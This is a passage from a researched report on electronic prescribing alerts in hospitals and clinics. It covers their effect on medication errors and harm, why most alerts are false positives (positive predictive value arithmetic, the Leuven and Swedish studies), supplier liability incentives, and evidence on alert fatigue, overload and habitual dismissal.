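Reviews of electronic prescribing as a whole report larger effects. Roumeliotis, Sniderman and Adams-Webber (2019), in *Effect of Electronic Prescribing Strategies on Medication Error and Harm in Hospital*, pooled 11 studies and found that medication errors were about three quarters less frequent with electronic prescribing than without it (relative risk 0.24, 95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.46). The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Electronic prescribing systems and their impact on patient safety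 in hospitals* (2021) also concludes that several pooled analyses give confidence that electronic prescribing reduces prescribing errors.

Alerts don't account for all of this improvement. Several of the studies compared electronic orders with handwritten ones, and an electronic form prevents illegible and incomplete prescriptions even without alerts. None of the randomized trials in Roumeliotis and colleagues' review measured medication errors.

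*Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* describes a trial in which a children's hospital introduced electronic prescribing to eight groups of patients in random order, so that groups still waiting could serve as a comparison. Over the first 70 days, the overall error rate did not change significantly, but errors with the potential to harm a patient rose by 62 percent. A year after the introduction, errors were 36 percent below their original level. The later figure comes from a before-and-after comparison, because every group had the new system by then. Even so, measuring errors only in the first two months or only after a year would have given an incomplete picture of the system's safety.

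### Do patients come to less harm?

Prescribing errors are much more common than injuries, and most errors do no harm. The children's hospital trial covered 35,260 medication orders, but few of the errors were linked to harm. Studies large enough to detect a drop in errors are therefore often too small to detect a drop in injuries.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, 11 of which reported patient outcomes. Seven of these found benefits, including fewer falls, less kidney damage, fewer serious adverse drug events and shorter hospital stays. The strongest support comes from a Dutch randomized trial, one of the two that concealed the allocation, in which interaction alerts reduced high-risk drug combinations and shortened stays in intensive care. Another study found more infections after surgery when alerts were used, although the researchers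 considered the rate acceptable. In a trial of a near-hard stop for warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, some patients received a necessary antibiotic late.

Roumeliotis and colleagues pooled several measures of harm, all from evidence they rated as very low in quality:

| Outcome | Studies | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse drug events | 2 | 0.52 (0.40 to 0.68) |
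| Preventable adverse drug events | 3 | 0.55 (0.30 to 1.01) |
| Death | 9 | 0.97 (0.79 to 1.19) |

The review concludes that electronic prescribing reduced adverse drug events but had no effect on other patient outcomes. "No effect" is too strong for preventable adverse drug events, because the estimate is almost the same as for all adverse drug events and the interval ranges from a 70 percent reduction to no change. The result for deaths is also weak evidence about prescribing alerts, because many of the studies in the review tested other tools, such as programs that adjust insulin doses or help doctors choose an antibiotic.

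The pooled result, a 48 percent reduction in adverse drug events, is somewhat suspect. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cites an estimate that 27 percent of adverse drug events in hospital are preventable. If that estimate is right, even perfect prescribing software could not prevent 48 percent of them. Either the patients in those two studies had unusually many preventable events, or the studies overstate the effect.

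AHRQ is more cautious. It found moderate-strength evidence that order entry with decision support reduces medication errors, but low-strength evidence that it prevents adverse drug events. For systems that developers had improved or targeted at particular problems, it found moderate-strength evidence of both benefits. It could not quantify the net benefit because researchers have generally measured the benefits in some hospitals and the harms, such as alert fatigue and wrong overrides, in others.

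### Dangerous orders that produce no alert

Both lines of research depend on an alert appearing. Hospitals can enter dangerous orders for fictitious patients to measure how often an alert fails to appear.

Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital and the University of Utah designed the main test of this kind, and the Leapfrog Group, which rates US hospitals, runs it as part of its annual survey. Each hospital enters made-up orders in its own system, and the score depends on whether the system gives a suitable warning. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* explains that the orders are based on real cases in which a preventable drug event seriously harmed or killed a patient.

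*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2020) tracked how well systems at more than 2,300 hospitals caught test orders modelled on ones that had seriously harmed people. The average score rose from 53.9 percent in 2009 to 65.6 percent in 2018, according to a summary in Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing?* (2021). On average, the systems therefore still missed about a third of these orders. By 2018 they caught 98.4 percent of the allergy problems but only 33.2 percent of the orders for a drug that was dangerous because of the patient's diagnosis. Catching a diagnosis problem requires an accurate, coded list of the patient's illnesses as well as a drug rule.

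It is unclear how much these scores matter to patients. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, published in January 2026, cites an earlier finding that preventable adverse drug events were 43 percent lower for every 5 percent increase in a hospital's score. If higher scores caused that reduction, and "5 percent" means 5 percentage points, the rise in scores from 2009 to 2018 would have cut such events by nearly three quarters, which seems far too large. High-scoring hospitals probably differ from others in many ways that also protect patients.

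The 2026 study also tested a commercial drug database with all its checks switched on. The database scored 94 percent, so it contained rules for nearly all the dangerous orders in the test. Hospitals do not always use every check, and some have good reason not to, because the same rules also produce alerts for patients in no danger.

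## Why most alerts are false positives

Clinicians write far more harmless orders than dangerous ones, so even an accurate check can produce mostly false alerts. The usual measure of this is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that point to a real problem.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

The PPV depends on three quantities:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

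Sensitivity is the share of dangerous orders that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of safe orders that do not. Prevalence is the share of all orders that are dangerous. The numerator of the fraction is the share of all orders that produce a true alert, and the denominator adds the share that produce a false alert.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 orders, 1 percent are dangerous, and the check that screens them has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent. It catches 90 of the 100 dangerous orders. It also flags 10 percent of the 9,900 safe orders, producing 990 false alerts. The positive predictive value (PPV) is 90 divided by 1,080, or 8.3 percent, so a doctor who assumed that every alert was false would be right about eleven times out of twelve.

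The table changes one quantity at a time in the same invented example.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 100 | 990 | 9.2% |
| Specificity rises to 99.1% | 90 | 89 | 50% |
| 10% of orders are dangerous | 900 | 900 | 50% |

Catching every dangerous order barely changes the PPV. Reaching 50 percent through specificity alone requires the check to flag fewer than one in 100 safe orders, down from one in ten. In the last row, the original check also reaches 50 percent because it runs only on orders that are more likely to be dangerous.

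Both effects show up in real systems. Carli and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry*, reviewed 17 studies of how accurate prescribing alerts are. One alert, for a dangerous fall in blood platelets caused by the blood thinner heparin, had a sensitivity and specificity of 87 percent each, close to the invented example, but a PPV of only 2.3 percent. The formula implies that about 0.35 percent of the cases it checked were real. In another study in the review, an alert for high potassium had a PPV of 50 percent in patients whose blood tests showed poor kidney function and 16 percent in the others.

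### Measured values

Carli and colleagues report that most positive predictive values (PPVs) fell between 20 and 40 percent, but their table gives PPVs for 15 of the 17 studies, and in eight of those every value is below 20 percent. PPVs ranged from 0 to 97 percent overall, from 1.6 to 48 percent for interaction alerts, and from 2.3 to 83 percent for alerts that used a laboratory result. In one hospital's system, eight of the ten least relevant alerts were interaction alerts.

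Some of this spread comes from differences in how studies defined a true alert. Reviewers in one study counted an alert as true if it led to advice or action to prevent harm. In another, they counted it as true if it agreed with Lexicomp, a commercial drug reference. That comparison tests whether the rule is standard, not whether the patient was in danger. A third study counted an alert as true if the physician then wrote orders consistent with it, so its PPV measures how often physicians accepted alerts.

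An alert with a higher PPV can also miss more cases. One research team tried several triggers for an alert about drugs that lower the platelet count. An alert for any count below a fixed limit was correct in 73 of 204 cases (36 percent). An alert for a drop of at least half between two tests was correct in 10 of 12 cases (83 percent), but it produced only 10 true alerts, compared with 73 for the first trigger.

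But a program can produce fewer false positives without missing more interactions. Carli and colleagues also list a comparison of two interaction-checking programs on a neurology service. The programs had PPVs of 24 and 48 percent but almost the same sensitivity, at 71 and 72 percent. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that 79.7 percent of sampled alerts from a machine-learning system at two Boston medical centers were clinically valid.

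The most detailed evidence on ordinary interaction alerts in primary care comes from two Swedish health centers. Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues (2022), in *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, studied 274 patients aged 65 or over who took at least two drugs. The national interaction database produced 405 alerts for 151 of them. Two general practitioners, one of them also a clinical pharmacologist, read each patient's records from the previous two and a half years and decided whether the alert justified further action before the next regular visit.

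Of the 405 alerts, 35 (9 percent) deserved action. The share rose steeply with the severity grade, from none of the 199 alerts in the lowest grade to 31 of 197 in the middle grade and 4 of 9 in the highest. About half of all the alerts were in the lowest grade, which the database uses for interactions whose clinical relevance is uncertain or varies. Twenty-three alerts came with the recommendation that no action was required.

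Many of the other 91 percent of alerts described a real interaction that someone was already managing. For example, all 20 middle-grade alerts involving warfarin concerned patients who were already having regular clotting tests. Tukukino and colleagues suggest that the alerts may have helped prompt this testing. The study also looked at drugs already on the patients' lists, so it missed cases where a doctor had heeded an alert and dropped one of the drugs. The PPV at the moment of prescribing may well be higher than 9 percent.

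The judgments were also not very reliable. Before discussing the cases, the two doctors agreed on 86 percent of the alerts, but two people who mostly answer "no" will often agree by chance, and the doctors' kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.44. If two specialists with the full record disagree this much about which alerts matter, a simple rule can't be expected to be right every time.

### Where the false alerts come from

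The interaction check in Leuven shows that a carefully chosen rule can still be wrong nearly every time. Physicians and pharmacists there reviewed the most serious interactions in a commercial database and regraded them for the hospital. Van De Sijpe and colleagues report that the interactions graded "very severe" produced 38,409 alerts in two years, for 64 kinds of drug pair. One combination accounted for 49.8 percent of the alerts.

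That combination was one of the newer anticoagulant tablets with another anticoagulant, usually an injected heparin. Taking both at once can cause serious bleeding, so the rule is sound. But doctors often switch patients from one to the other, and the software could not distinguish a switch from an overlap. It checked for interacting drugs from seven days before the new prescription to seven days after, so a patient who stopped the injections on Monday and started the tablets on Tuesday would set off the alert.

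A long window makes sense for a drug that stays in the body for days after the last dose, but Leuven used the same window for every drug pair. Doctors who overrode the anticoagulant alert most often typed "no concurrent therapy" as the reason, and the pharmacists who reviewed the overrides mostly agreed. The pharmacists checked 8,159 of these overrides and found both drugs still prescribed in 88 cases, or 1.1 percent. The doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88.

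These figures give a rough upper limit for the PPV. Doctors accepted 7.8 percent of the anticoagulant alerts. If every accepted alert was true, and 1.1 percent of the overridden ones were too, the PPV would be about 9 percent. It would be lower if doctors accepted some false alerts.

Another 32 percent of the alerts were for pairs of drugs that can each lengthen the QT interval on a heart tracing, which raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm. The software matched the drug names but did not use the patient's measured interval, even when the hospital had one. Doctors overrode these alerts because the interval was normal, they were already monitoring it, or the patient took one of the drugs only occasionally. The pharmacists objected to 3.7 percent of the overrides they reviewed, because the interval was too long or nobody had recorded it while the patient was on both drugs.

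| Leuven, "very severe" alerts | Alerts | Overrides reviewed | Pharmacist advised a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer anticoagulant with another anticoagulant | 19,143 | 8,159 | 88 (1.1%) |
| Two drugs that lengthen the QT interval | 12,227 | 3,959 | 146 (3.7%) |
| All other pairs | 7,039 | 2,202 | 219 (9.9%) |

Overrides were least likely to need correcting in the two groups that produced four fifths of the alerts. All three rows have the same severity grade, which describes how badly an interaction could hurt someone, not how likely it is to hurt a particular patient.

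Missing patient data has a similar effect elsewhere. In one hospital covered by Carli and colleagues, a basic check for interactions and duplicates had a PPV of 5.8 percent, compared with 17 percent for a more advanced check that also used information such as laboratory results and the patient's age and illnesses. Similarly, a rule that ignores how the patient takes the drug may treat a skin cream like a tablet, although much less of the drug in a cream usually reaches the blood.

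Many of the Swedish patients' alerts were about drugs they took only when needed. Tukukino and colleagues counted 41 in the middle grade alone. Five warned that the painkiller diclofenac, taken as needed, could weaken a blood pressure drug and harm the kidneys, but the assessors saw no reason to act. Nine others warned that paracetamol (acetaminophen) could increase the effect of warfarin, a risk the database associates with continuous use of more than two grams a day. A check that matches only the two drug names will show this warning even for a patient who takes a tablet for an occasional headache.

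Repeated alerts raise the override rate and lower the positive predictive value (PPV). The software does not account for steps a doctor has already taken, such as arranging blood tests or telling the patient to take two tablets at different times of day, so each repeat calls for no action, even if the first alert was useful.

Allergy alerts depend on the patient's allergy list, where entries are often added but seldom removed. An entry may record a childhood rash of unknown cause, or an upset stomach that was not an allergic reaction. It can stay on the list even after the patient has taken the same drug without trouble. Many systems also alert for related drugs, so one doubtful entry can trigger warnings about a whole family of antibiotics. An alert may therefore be false because nobody has corrected the record, even if the rule works as designed. This may be why reviewers judged nearly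 all allergy overrides appropriate.

### Why suppliers and hospitals keep weak warnings

Suppliers have a legal reason to keep a rule even when it is nearly always wrong. Suppose a rule is right for one patient in 1,000. If the supplier removes it and that patient bleeds to death, the family's lawyer can point to a known interaction that the product did not flag. Keeping it takes a few seconds from each of the other 999 patients' doctors, none of whom has a reason to sue. The unnecessary alerts may also lead a doctor to miss a different, valid warning, but any resulting injury would be very hard to trace back to this rule.

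Ridgely and Greenberg (2012) argue in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* that suppliers reason in much this way. The two RAND researchers report that suppliers' lawyers warned of claims over missing interactions, and that suppliers responded with "massively over-inclusive" warnings. Some suppliers also wrote contracts that stopped hospitals from changing the severity levels. Others disclaimed any warranty or made the hospital bear the cost of claims. Both researchers worked on a federal project to draw up a shorter list of important interactions, so they had an interest in showing that the existing lists were too long.

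Their search of court records suggests that the fear was out of proportion to the number of lawsuits. In a national database of verdicts and settlements, a search for drug interactions returned 22 results, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims against physicians over an interaction. A search for "medical malpractice" returned more than 10,000. They found almost no appeals court decisions on the subject, and at the time no court had applied product liability standards to computer software.

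A long list of warnings might not even make a supplier legally safer. Ridgely and Greenberg point out that a plaintiff could call the excess of warnings a design defect because it makes the important ones useless. They could not say whether a long or a shorter list carried the greater legal risk. But a company can be cautious without a record of lost cases, and it doesn't have to explain why it left a warning in.

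An extra alert may protect the software supplier while adding to the evidence against the doctor. US courts generally allow a drug maker to meet its duty to patients by warning the prescribing doctor, who then becomes responsible for the decision. Ridgely and Greenberg expect courts to treat the makers of prescribing software similarly. A plaintiff can also use the log of dismissed alerts as evidence. The two researchers had already warned in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* (2011) that too many alerts could increase physicians' malpractice risk.

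Adjustable severity levels have since given hospitals more control, but a hospital committee that switches off a supplier's warning will have to defend that decision if a patient is later harmed, while nobody has to defend leaving the supplier's settings alone.

The market may also favor long lists, because a supplier sells to hospitals with very different patients. In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) found much higher rates of both alerts and overrides with a commercial system than with the older one it replaced. They found no adverse drug events among 43 overridden alerts for drug pairs that the system listed as never to be combined, though 43 cases are too few to rule out a rare harm.

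Governments have mostly paid hospitals for having checks, regardless of their accuracy. A hospital could meet the US requirement to keep interaction checks switched on whether its alerts had a positive predictive value of 5 percent or 50 percent. Belgium has offered similar payments since 2016, under criteria that promote interaction checks. Van De Sijpe and colleagues caution that hospitals still have to make careful choices about a basic system to avoid alert fatigue.

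US certification rules are changing. ONC's proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria for health software and revised seven more, and its *HTI-5 Final Rule* refocuses the program on data exchange. Removing the requirement to have the check would not by itself eliminate weak alert rules, because suppliers' fear of lawsuits doesn't depend on certification.

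A shared list of drug interactions could spread the blame for leaving one out. Ridgely and Greenberg cite the Netherlands, where all order-entry systems draw their interaction alerts from one national database. They wanted US professional associations to endorse a similar national list, so that courts would accept it as part of ordinary good practice. A supplier could then defend leaving out a minor interaction by showing that the profession's list also omitted it.

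### When a low PPV is acceptable

Suppliers have a better argument for keeping alerts than fear of lawsuits. People install smoke detectors even though they go off for burnt toast far more often than for fires. An alert rule is worth keeping if its true alerts do more good than its false ones do harm. If a true alert has benefit B and a false one does harm C, the break-even PPV is C / (B + C). If B is 99 times C, the rule is worth keeping at any PPV above 1 percent. For a supplier that bears almost none of the harm from false alerts, C is close to zero and nearly every rule looks worth keeping.

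In *An empirical model to estimate the potential impact of medication safety alerts*, Weingart, Simchowitz, Padolsky and their colleagues (2009) analyzed more than 270,000 prescriptions from a commercial system for outpatient care. Because prevented injuries can't be observed, they used a model to estimate the effect of the alerts. They found that alerts had probably prevented more than 400 adverse drug events, with over 300 alerts for each event prevented.

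An alert prevents an injury only if it is true, the doctor heeds it, and the danger would otherwise have caused harm. One prevented event per 300 alerts therefore doesn't mean a PPV of one in 300. In a hypothetical case, one alert in ten is true, doctors heed a third of the true ones, and one in ten of the dangers they avoid would have injured the patient. Together, these rates give one prevented injury per 300 alerts, although the PPV is 10 percent. If doctors heeded every true alert, the same rules would prevent three times as many injuries.

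If we consider only the time alerts take, the case for showing more of them is strong. If each takes ten seconds, 300 alerts take 50 minutes of clinicians' time, which seems reasonable for preventing an injury, especially a serious one. Even an alert that is almost always wrong could be worth keeping if it stops an overdose like the one at UCSF.

This argument is weaker if false alerts also make doctors less likely to respond to true ones, because C then includes some of the injuries that other alerts would have prevented. The average of 300 alerts per injury prevented also hides large differences between rules. Drug Store News' *Fewer e-prescribing alerts could save lives* quotes the researchers' conclusion that "a few alerts account for most of the benefit". The others must fire far more than 300 times for each injury they prevent. Weingart and colleagues recommended reducing or eliminating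 the alerts with little clinical value. Severe harm can justify a low PPV for a particular rule, but not keeping every rule in the database.

The doctors in Leuven were divided over such a rule. When Van De Sijpe and colleagues asked them which interaction alerts they found most and least useful, 56 named the anticoagulant alert among the least useful and 53 among the most useful. Only about a tenth of the hospital's physicians answered the survey. Both opinions are reasonable, because the alert is usually wrong, but in the rare cases when it is right the patient could bleed to death. Many of the false alerts come from the two-week window, which the hospital could shorten for this pair and still warn about patients who are taking both drugs.

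## How false alarms, overload and habit reduce responses to alerts

A doctor may click past a valid alert because she thinks alerts of its kind are usually wrong, is too busy to read it, has stopped noticing it, or dismisses every such box without thinking. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) separated overload from desensitization because the two call for different remedies. If clinicians have too much to sort through, a hospital should show fewer useless alerts. If they have grown used to an alert, the hospital might do better to retire it or change how it looks.

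The table adds two other explanations, reasoned discounting and habit, and gives the pattern that each one predicts.

| Explanation | Why the clinician does not respond | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned discounting | Alerts of this kind have usually been wrong | Responses differ by alert type, and recover once clinicians learn that an alert has become more accurate |
| Overload | There is too much information to pick out what matters | Responses fall when several alerts arrive together or the work is complex, and recover when the pressure eases |
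| Desensitization | The alert has lost its novelty | Responses to a new alert start high and then decline, even if its accuracy stays the same |
| Habit | The sight of the alert triggers a click | Dismissals are very fast, earlier dismissals predict later ones, and better content makes little difference |

More than one explanation can apply to the same doctor. A resident might read an alert carefully at first, conclude that it is usually wrong, and dismiss it out of habit a few months later.

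### When an alert is worth reading

Ignoring an alert can be a sensible use of time. The doctor pays the cost of reading, c, every time, but gets the benefit, B, only when the alert points to a real problem. Reading therefore pays only if

PPV × B > c

where PPV is the alert's positive predictive value. The threshold is c / B, so if the benefit is 20 times the cost, an alert is worth reading when its PPV is above 5 percent. At a PPV of 10 percent, reading 100 alerts costs 100 units of effort and returns 200. At 1 percent it returns only 20.

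The result of the rule can differ between kinds of alert from the same system. In the Swedish study of older patients, 16 percent of the middle-grade interaction alerts deserved action, and none of the lowest-grade ones did. With a threshold of 5 percent, a doctor following the rule would read the middle-grade alerts and skip the lowest-grade ones.

Clinicians' tolerance for false alarms depends partly on how bad the harm would be. One clinician interviewed at Brigham and Women's Hospital for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said that for more serious things, "having false positives is tolerable".

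The value of a true warning also depends on what the doctor already knows. A warning about warfarin is of little use to a doctor who has just ordered the clotting test. This could be one reason why nurse practitioners in Ancker and colleagues' study were over four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, even after adjustment for how ill their patients were. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners, who have less training in pharmacology, may be more willing to follow the software's advice.

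A doctor who stops reading an alert because it is usually wrong also stops finding out how often it is right. If the hospital improves the rule so that its positive predictive value rises from 2 to 30 percent, she will go on skipping the alert until someone tells her or a patient comes to harm. Her overrides would be hard to distinguish from habit using the log alone.

### What people do with unreliable alarms

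Psychologists studied false alarms long before hospitals had prescribing alerts. Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes how a false alarm weakens people's reaction to the next warning. In an experiment that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton published in 1995, participants worked on a task while alarms of varying reliability went off. Most participants responded to about the same percentage of alarms as were true, a pattern called probability matching. A minority responded to all of the alarms or none.

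Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians' response rates may reflect the same tendency. If so, clinicians are doing worse than the reading rule would allow. Suppose a system shows 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are true. One doctor reads them all, judges each correctly and accepts the 100 true ones. Another matches the PPV of 10 percent by accepting 100 alerts without reading them, and on average only 10 of those are true. Both doctors override 90 percent of alerts, but the second has overridden 90 true alerts and changed 90 orders that were fine. Real override rates of around 90 percent could result from either doctor's behavior.

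Frequent false alarms may also worsen performance on the main task because people have to divide their attention, according to work by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) that Ancker and colleagues cite. Prescribers' work may suffer in this way even when they dismiss an alert unread.

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished compliance, which means acting when a system warns, from reliance, which means taking no precautions when it is silent. A doctor who rarely complies may still rely heavily on the system, clicking past every interaction alert but assuming that an order with no alert must be safe. That assumption is risky because systems miss about a third of the dangerous orders in hospital tests.

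*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients' pulse, breathing and other signs, includes 48 studies that examined alerting. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, and some linked frequent, unspecific alerts to staff responding less. These findings give some evidence from hospital practice, but they are only loosely comparable to prescribing alerts because the alarms concern a patient's condition rather than a medication order.

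### Overload in New York clinics

Ancker and colleagues ran the most direct test of overload against desensitization. They used records from January 2010 to June 2013 from the Institute for Family Health, a network of community health centers in and around New York City. The 112 primary care clinicians in the study (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,203 drug interaction and allergy alerts. A typical clinician saw more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year.

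The researchers compared each clinician's acceptance rate with the amount of work (patients and visits per year) and its complexity (alerts per visit and how many illnesses the patients had). They could not check a million alerts by hand for relevance, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. A repeat was an alert the same clinician had already received for the same patient in the same year. Repeats made up about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and almost a third of the drug alerts.

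Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. These reductions are relative, so if a clinician who averages three reminders per visit accepts 20 percent of them, a similar clinician who averages four would be expected to accept 14 percent. Clinicians' workload had no detectable effect on acceptance.

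Because these results compare clinicians with one another, it is uncertain whether repeated reminders lead clinicians to ignore them or ignoring reminders leads to repeats. A clinician who ignores a reminder about an overdue test may well see it again at the next visit, because the test is still overdue. Clinicians were also almost twice as likely to accept a reminder for each additional drug alert per visit, which fits poorly with overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as patients taking many drugs, explains this.

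The study provides much less evidence about drug alerts, the main subject of the research on overrides. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them, so acceptance could hardly fall further. The estimated effect of repeats was similar to that for reminders, but it was not statistically significant after adjustment. The estimate for additional drug alerts per visit was so imprecise that it was compatible with acceptance falling by more than half or rising fourfold. When clinicians overrode the first alert, they overrode 99.9 percent of the repeats, which could reflect habit or could just mean that the original decision was still sound.

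A 2011 chart review of warfarin interactions by Miller, Boro and colleagues, which Ancker and colleagues cite, provides better evidence on drug alerts. Expert reviewers judged which overrides were inappropriate, and the only factor that predicted these was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. Inappropriate overrides were more likely when there were more of these alerts, which fits the overload explanation well.

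Studies conflict on how overall alert volume affects acceptance. Of the 60 articles reviewed in *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, two measured the effect of alert frequency on acceptance, and they found significant effects in opposite directions. The total number of alerts may matter less than what else appears with an alert and how much of it the clinician has seen before.

### Does the response to an alert fade?

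Ancker and colleagues tracked 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study. Only one reminder showed the early peak and later drop that would be expected if desensitization were the main problem. It was a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, and acceptance probably fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

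Six reminders are not many, and these clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year. They may already have been as desensitized to alerts in general as they were going to get when the new ones arrived.

Doctors in another study did respond less over time. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) examined alerts that asked doctors to consider a patient for a clinical trial. According to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, 178 physicians received 907 of these alerts in 36 weeks. They responded to about half at first, and the rate fell by 2.7 percent every two weeks, ending between 30 and 40 percent. Health Data Management's *Study* adds that referrals to the trial fell faster than responses did, so a smaller share of responses led to a referral.

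Two differences between recruitment alerts and drug alerts could explain the decline. A recruitment alert doesn't protect the patient from a mistake, and the doctor may already have discussed the trial with the patients most likely to join. Still, *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* provides some similar evidence for drug alerts. Overrides increased over 18 months at a large hospital. They increased most among the doctors who received the most alerts, and more among trainees than among senior faculty.

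In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) examined whether other alerts can make physicians less responsive to a good one. They studied a passive alert at UCLA Health that appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. The physician could respond by adding a diagnosis, opening guidance, or recording that the patient was already in treatment or had refused it. Because these options suited many situations, physicians had less reason to ignore this alert than a typical drug warning.

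The data cover 418 physicians and 55,649 visits. Murad and colleagues counted the reminders of this general kind, excluding medication alerts, that each physician had seen in the previous 90 days. They also counted how many others appeared during the same visit.

| Alerts seen in previous 90 days | Adjusted chance of a response |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% |
| 125–333 | 42.0% |
| 334–720 | 31.5% |
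| More than 720 | 19.8% |

Physicians with the heaviest recent exposure to alerts were half as likely to respond as those with the lightest. Competing alerts in the same visit had a smaller effect. The chance of a response fell from 35.2 percent with no competing alerts to 29.7 percent with three or more. This effect appeared only among physicians in the middle two exposure groups. Murad and colleagues suggest that physicians with few recent alerts could cope with extra ones, while those with the most had already stopped responding.

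Physicians responded to 50 to 60 percent of the depression alerts until June 2019, when the average number of competing alerts per visit rose from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then declined gradually over many months. This suggests that a shortage of attention during the visit was not the only cause, because that alone should have produced a sudden drop.

The link between recent exposure and response held when the researchers compared each physician with his or her own record at other times. Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, so they could not test this. But the model did not adjust for the date, and exposure was rising while responses were falling, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the link. Even so, doctors may have been judging reminders as a group. If they were weighing the depression alert on its own merits, it is hard to see why the number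 of other reminders they had seen would matter, since it affected neither the alert's trigger nor its purpose.

### Dismissal without reading

In *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, Baysari, Tariq and colleagues (2016) think that when clinicians have too many alerts, overriding them becomes a habit. Cues in the surroundings trigger this habit, in their view, and clinicians repeat it automatically, with little conscious intention. They consider it unlikely that these clinicians read an alert and decide it is irrelevant before overriding it, as much of this research assumes.

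*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) examined the role of habit using the log of a reminder about urinary catheters at a hospital campus in Singapore. Because the risk of infection rises the longer a catheter stays in, the reminder prompted doctors to order its removal or give a reason for keeping it. It reappeared every time a doctor opened the patient's record until someone did one or the other. Over about 20 months, 1,152 doctors received 66,049 of these reminders and dismissed 91.2 percent.

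Physicians dismissed 72.5 percent of the reminders in under three seconds and 13 percent in under one second. The average time spent on a reminder fell from 5.9 seconds at a physician's first exposure to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth. Dismissal times were similar for interns and senior specialists.

Wang and colleagues also gave each physician a habit score, H, which started at zero and changed after every reminder:

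H(new) = H(old) + α × (a − H(old))

Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the reminder and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, the score is 0.10 after one dismissal, 0.19 after two and 0.65 after ten. If the physician then responds properly to the next reminder, the score falls only to 0.59. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with roughly 64 to 81 percent higher odds of dismissing the next reminder, depending on the value of α.

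That result is weaker evidence of habit than it looks, because the score is a running average of past dismissals, and a physician with a lasting reason to dismiss the reminder would also have a high score. For example, a doctor from another team who opens the record to check a blood result might reasonably always leave the catheter to the patient's own doctors. The model adjusted for many features of the patient and physician but could not adjust for unrecorded reasons like this one.

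The speed of the dismissals is more telling. Nobody can take in a new clinical message in under a second, but a physician who has seen this reminder many times can recognize it without rereading it, because it had only one message. Fast dismissal is more dangerous with interaction alerts, where boxes that look alike may concern a trivial interaction or warfarin with an antibiotic.

### What junior doctors describe

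Logs do not record what a doctor was thinking, so Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospitals for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). The doctors said they sometimes did not notice an alert at all, sometimes dismissed it because they recognized its title, color or layout, and sometimes tried to work out what it meant, which they found slow and tiring.

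Only the last of these consistently felt like fatigue. Many of the doctors considered quick dismissal efficient, and some said that alerts they dismissed quickly had still been useful prompts. Newton and colleagues suggest that rapid overriding may even protect doctors from mental strain. But the dismissals that take the least effort may be the riskiest for patients, because a doctor could mistake an important alert for a familiar one.

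The interviews contain support for all four explanations. One doctor compared repetitive alerts to the "boy who cried wolf". Another said the problem came "in waves" on busy days. Several had become less anxious about alerts over time, and one said that an error broke the habit only briefly before the brain "becomes complacent again". According to one doctor, brighter designs did not help for long, because an alert's color no longer mattered after it had popped up 20 times in a day.

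The doctors also described causes that would not appear in a log. New doctors watched colleagues click through alerts and learned that this was normal. When an alert went to a whole team, responding to it seemed to be nobody's job. A junior doctor entering a drug that a senior colleague had chosen might feel unable to change it ("someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it"). In the reading rule, B is then close to zero for the person who sees the alert, even if the danger to the patient is real.

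The doctors blamed irrelevant alerts, repeated alerts and several alerts arriving at once, but seldom the total number by itself. This is close to what Ancker and colleagues found in the records. However, a sample of twenty volunteers cannot show how common these problems are, and people cannot reliably report on alerts they never noticed.

### Whether it is fatigue, and how to measure it

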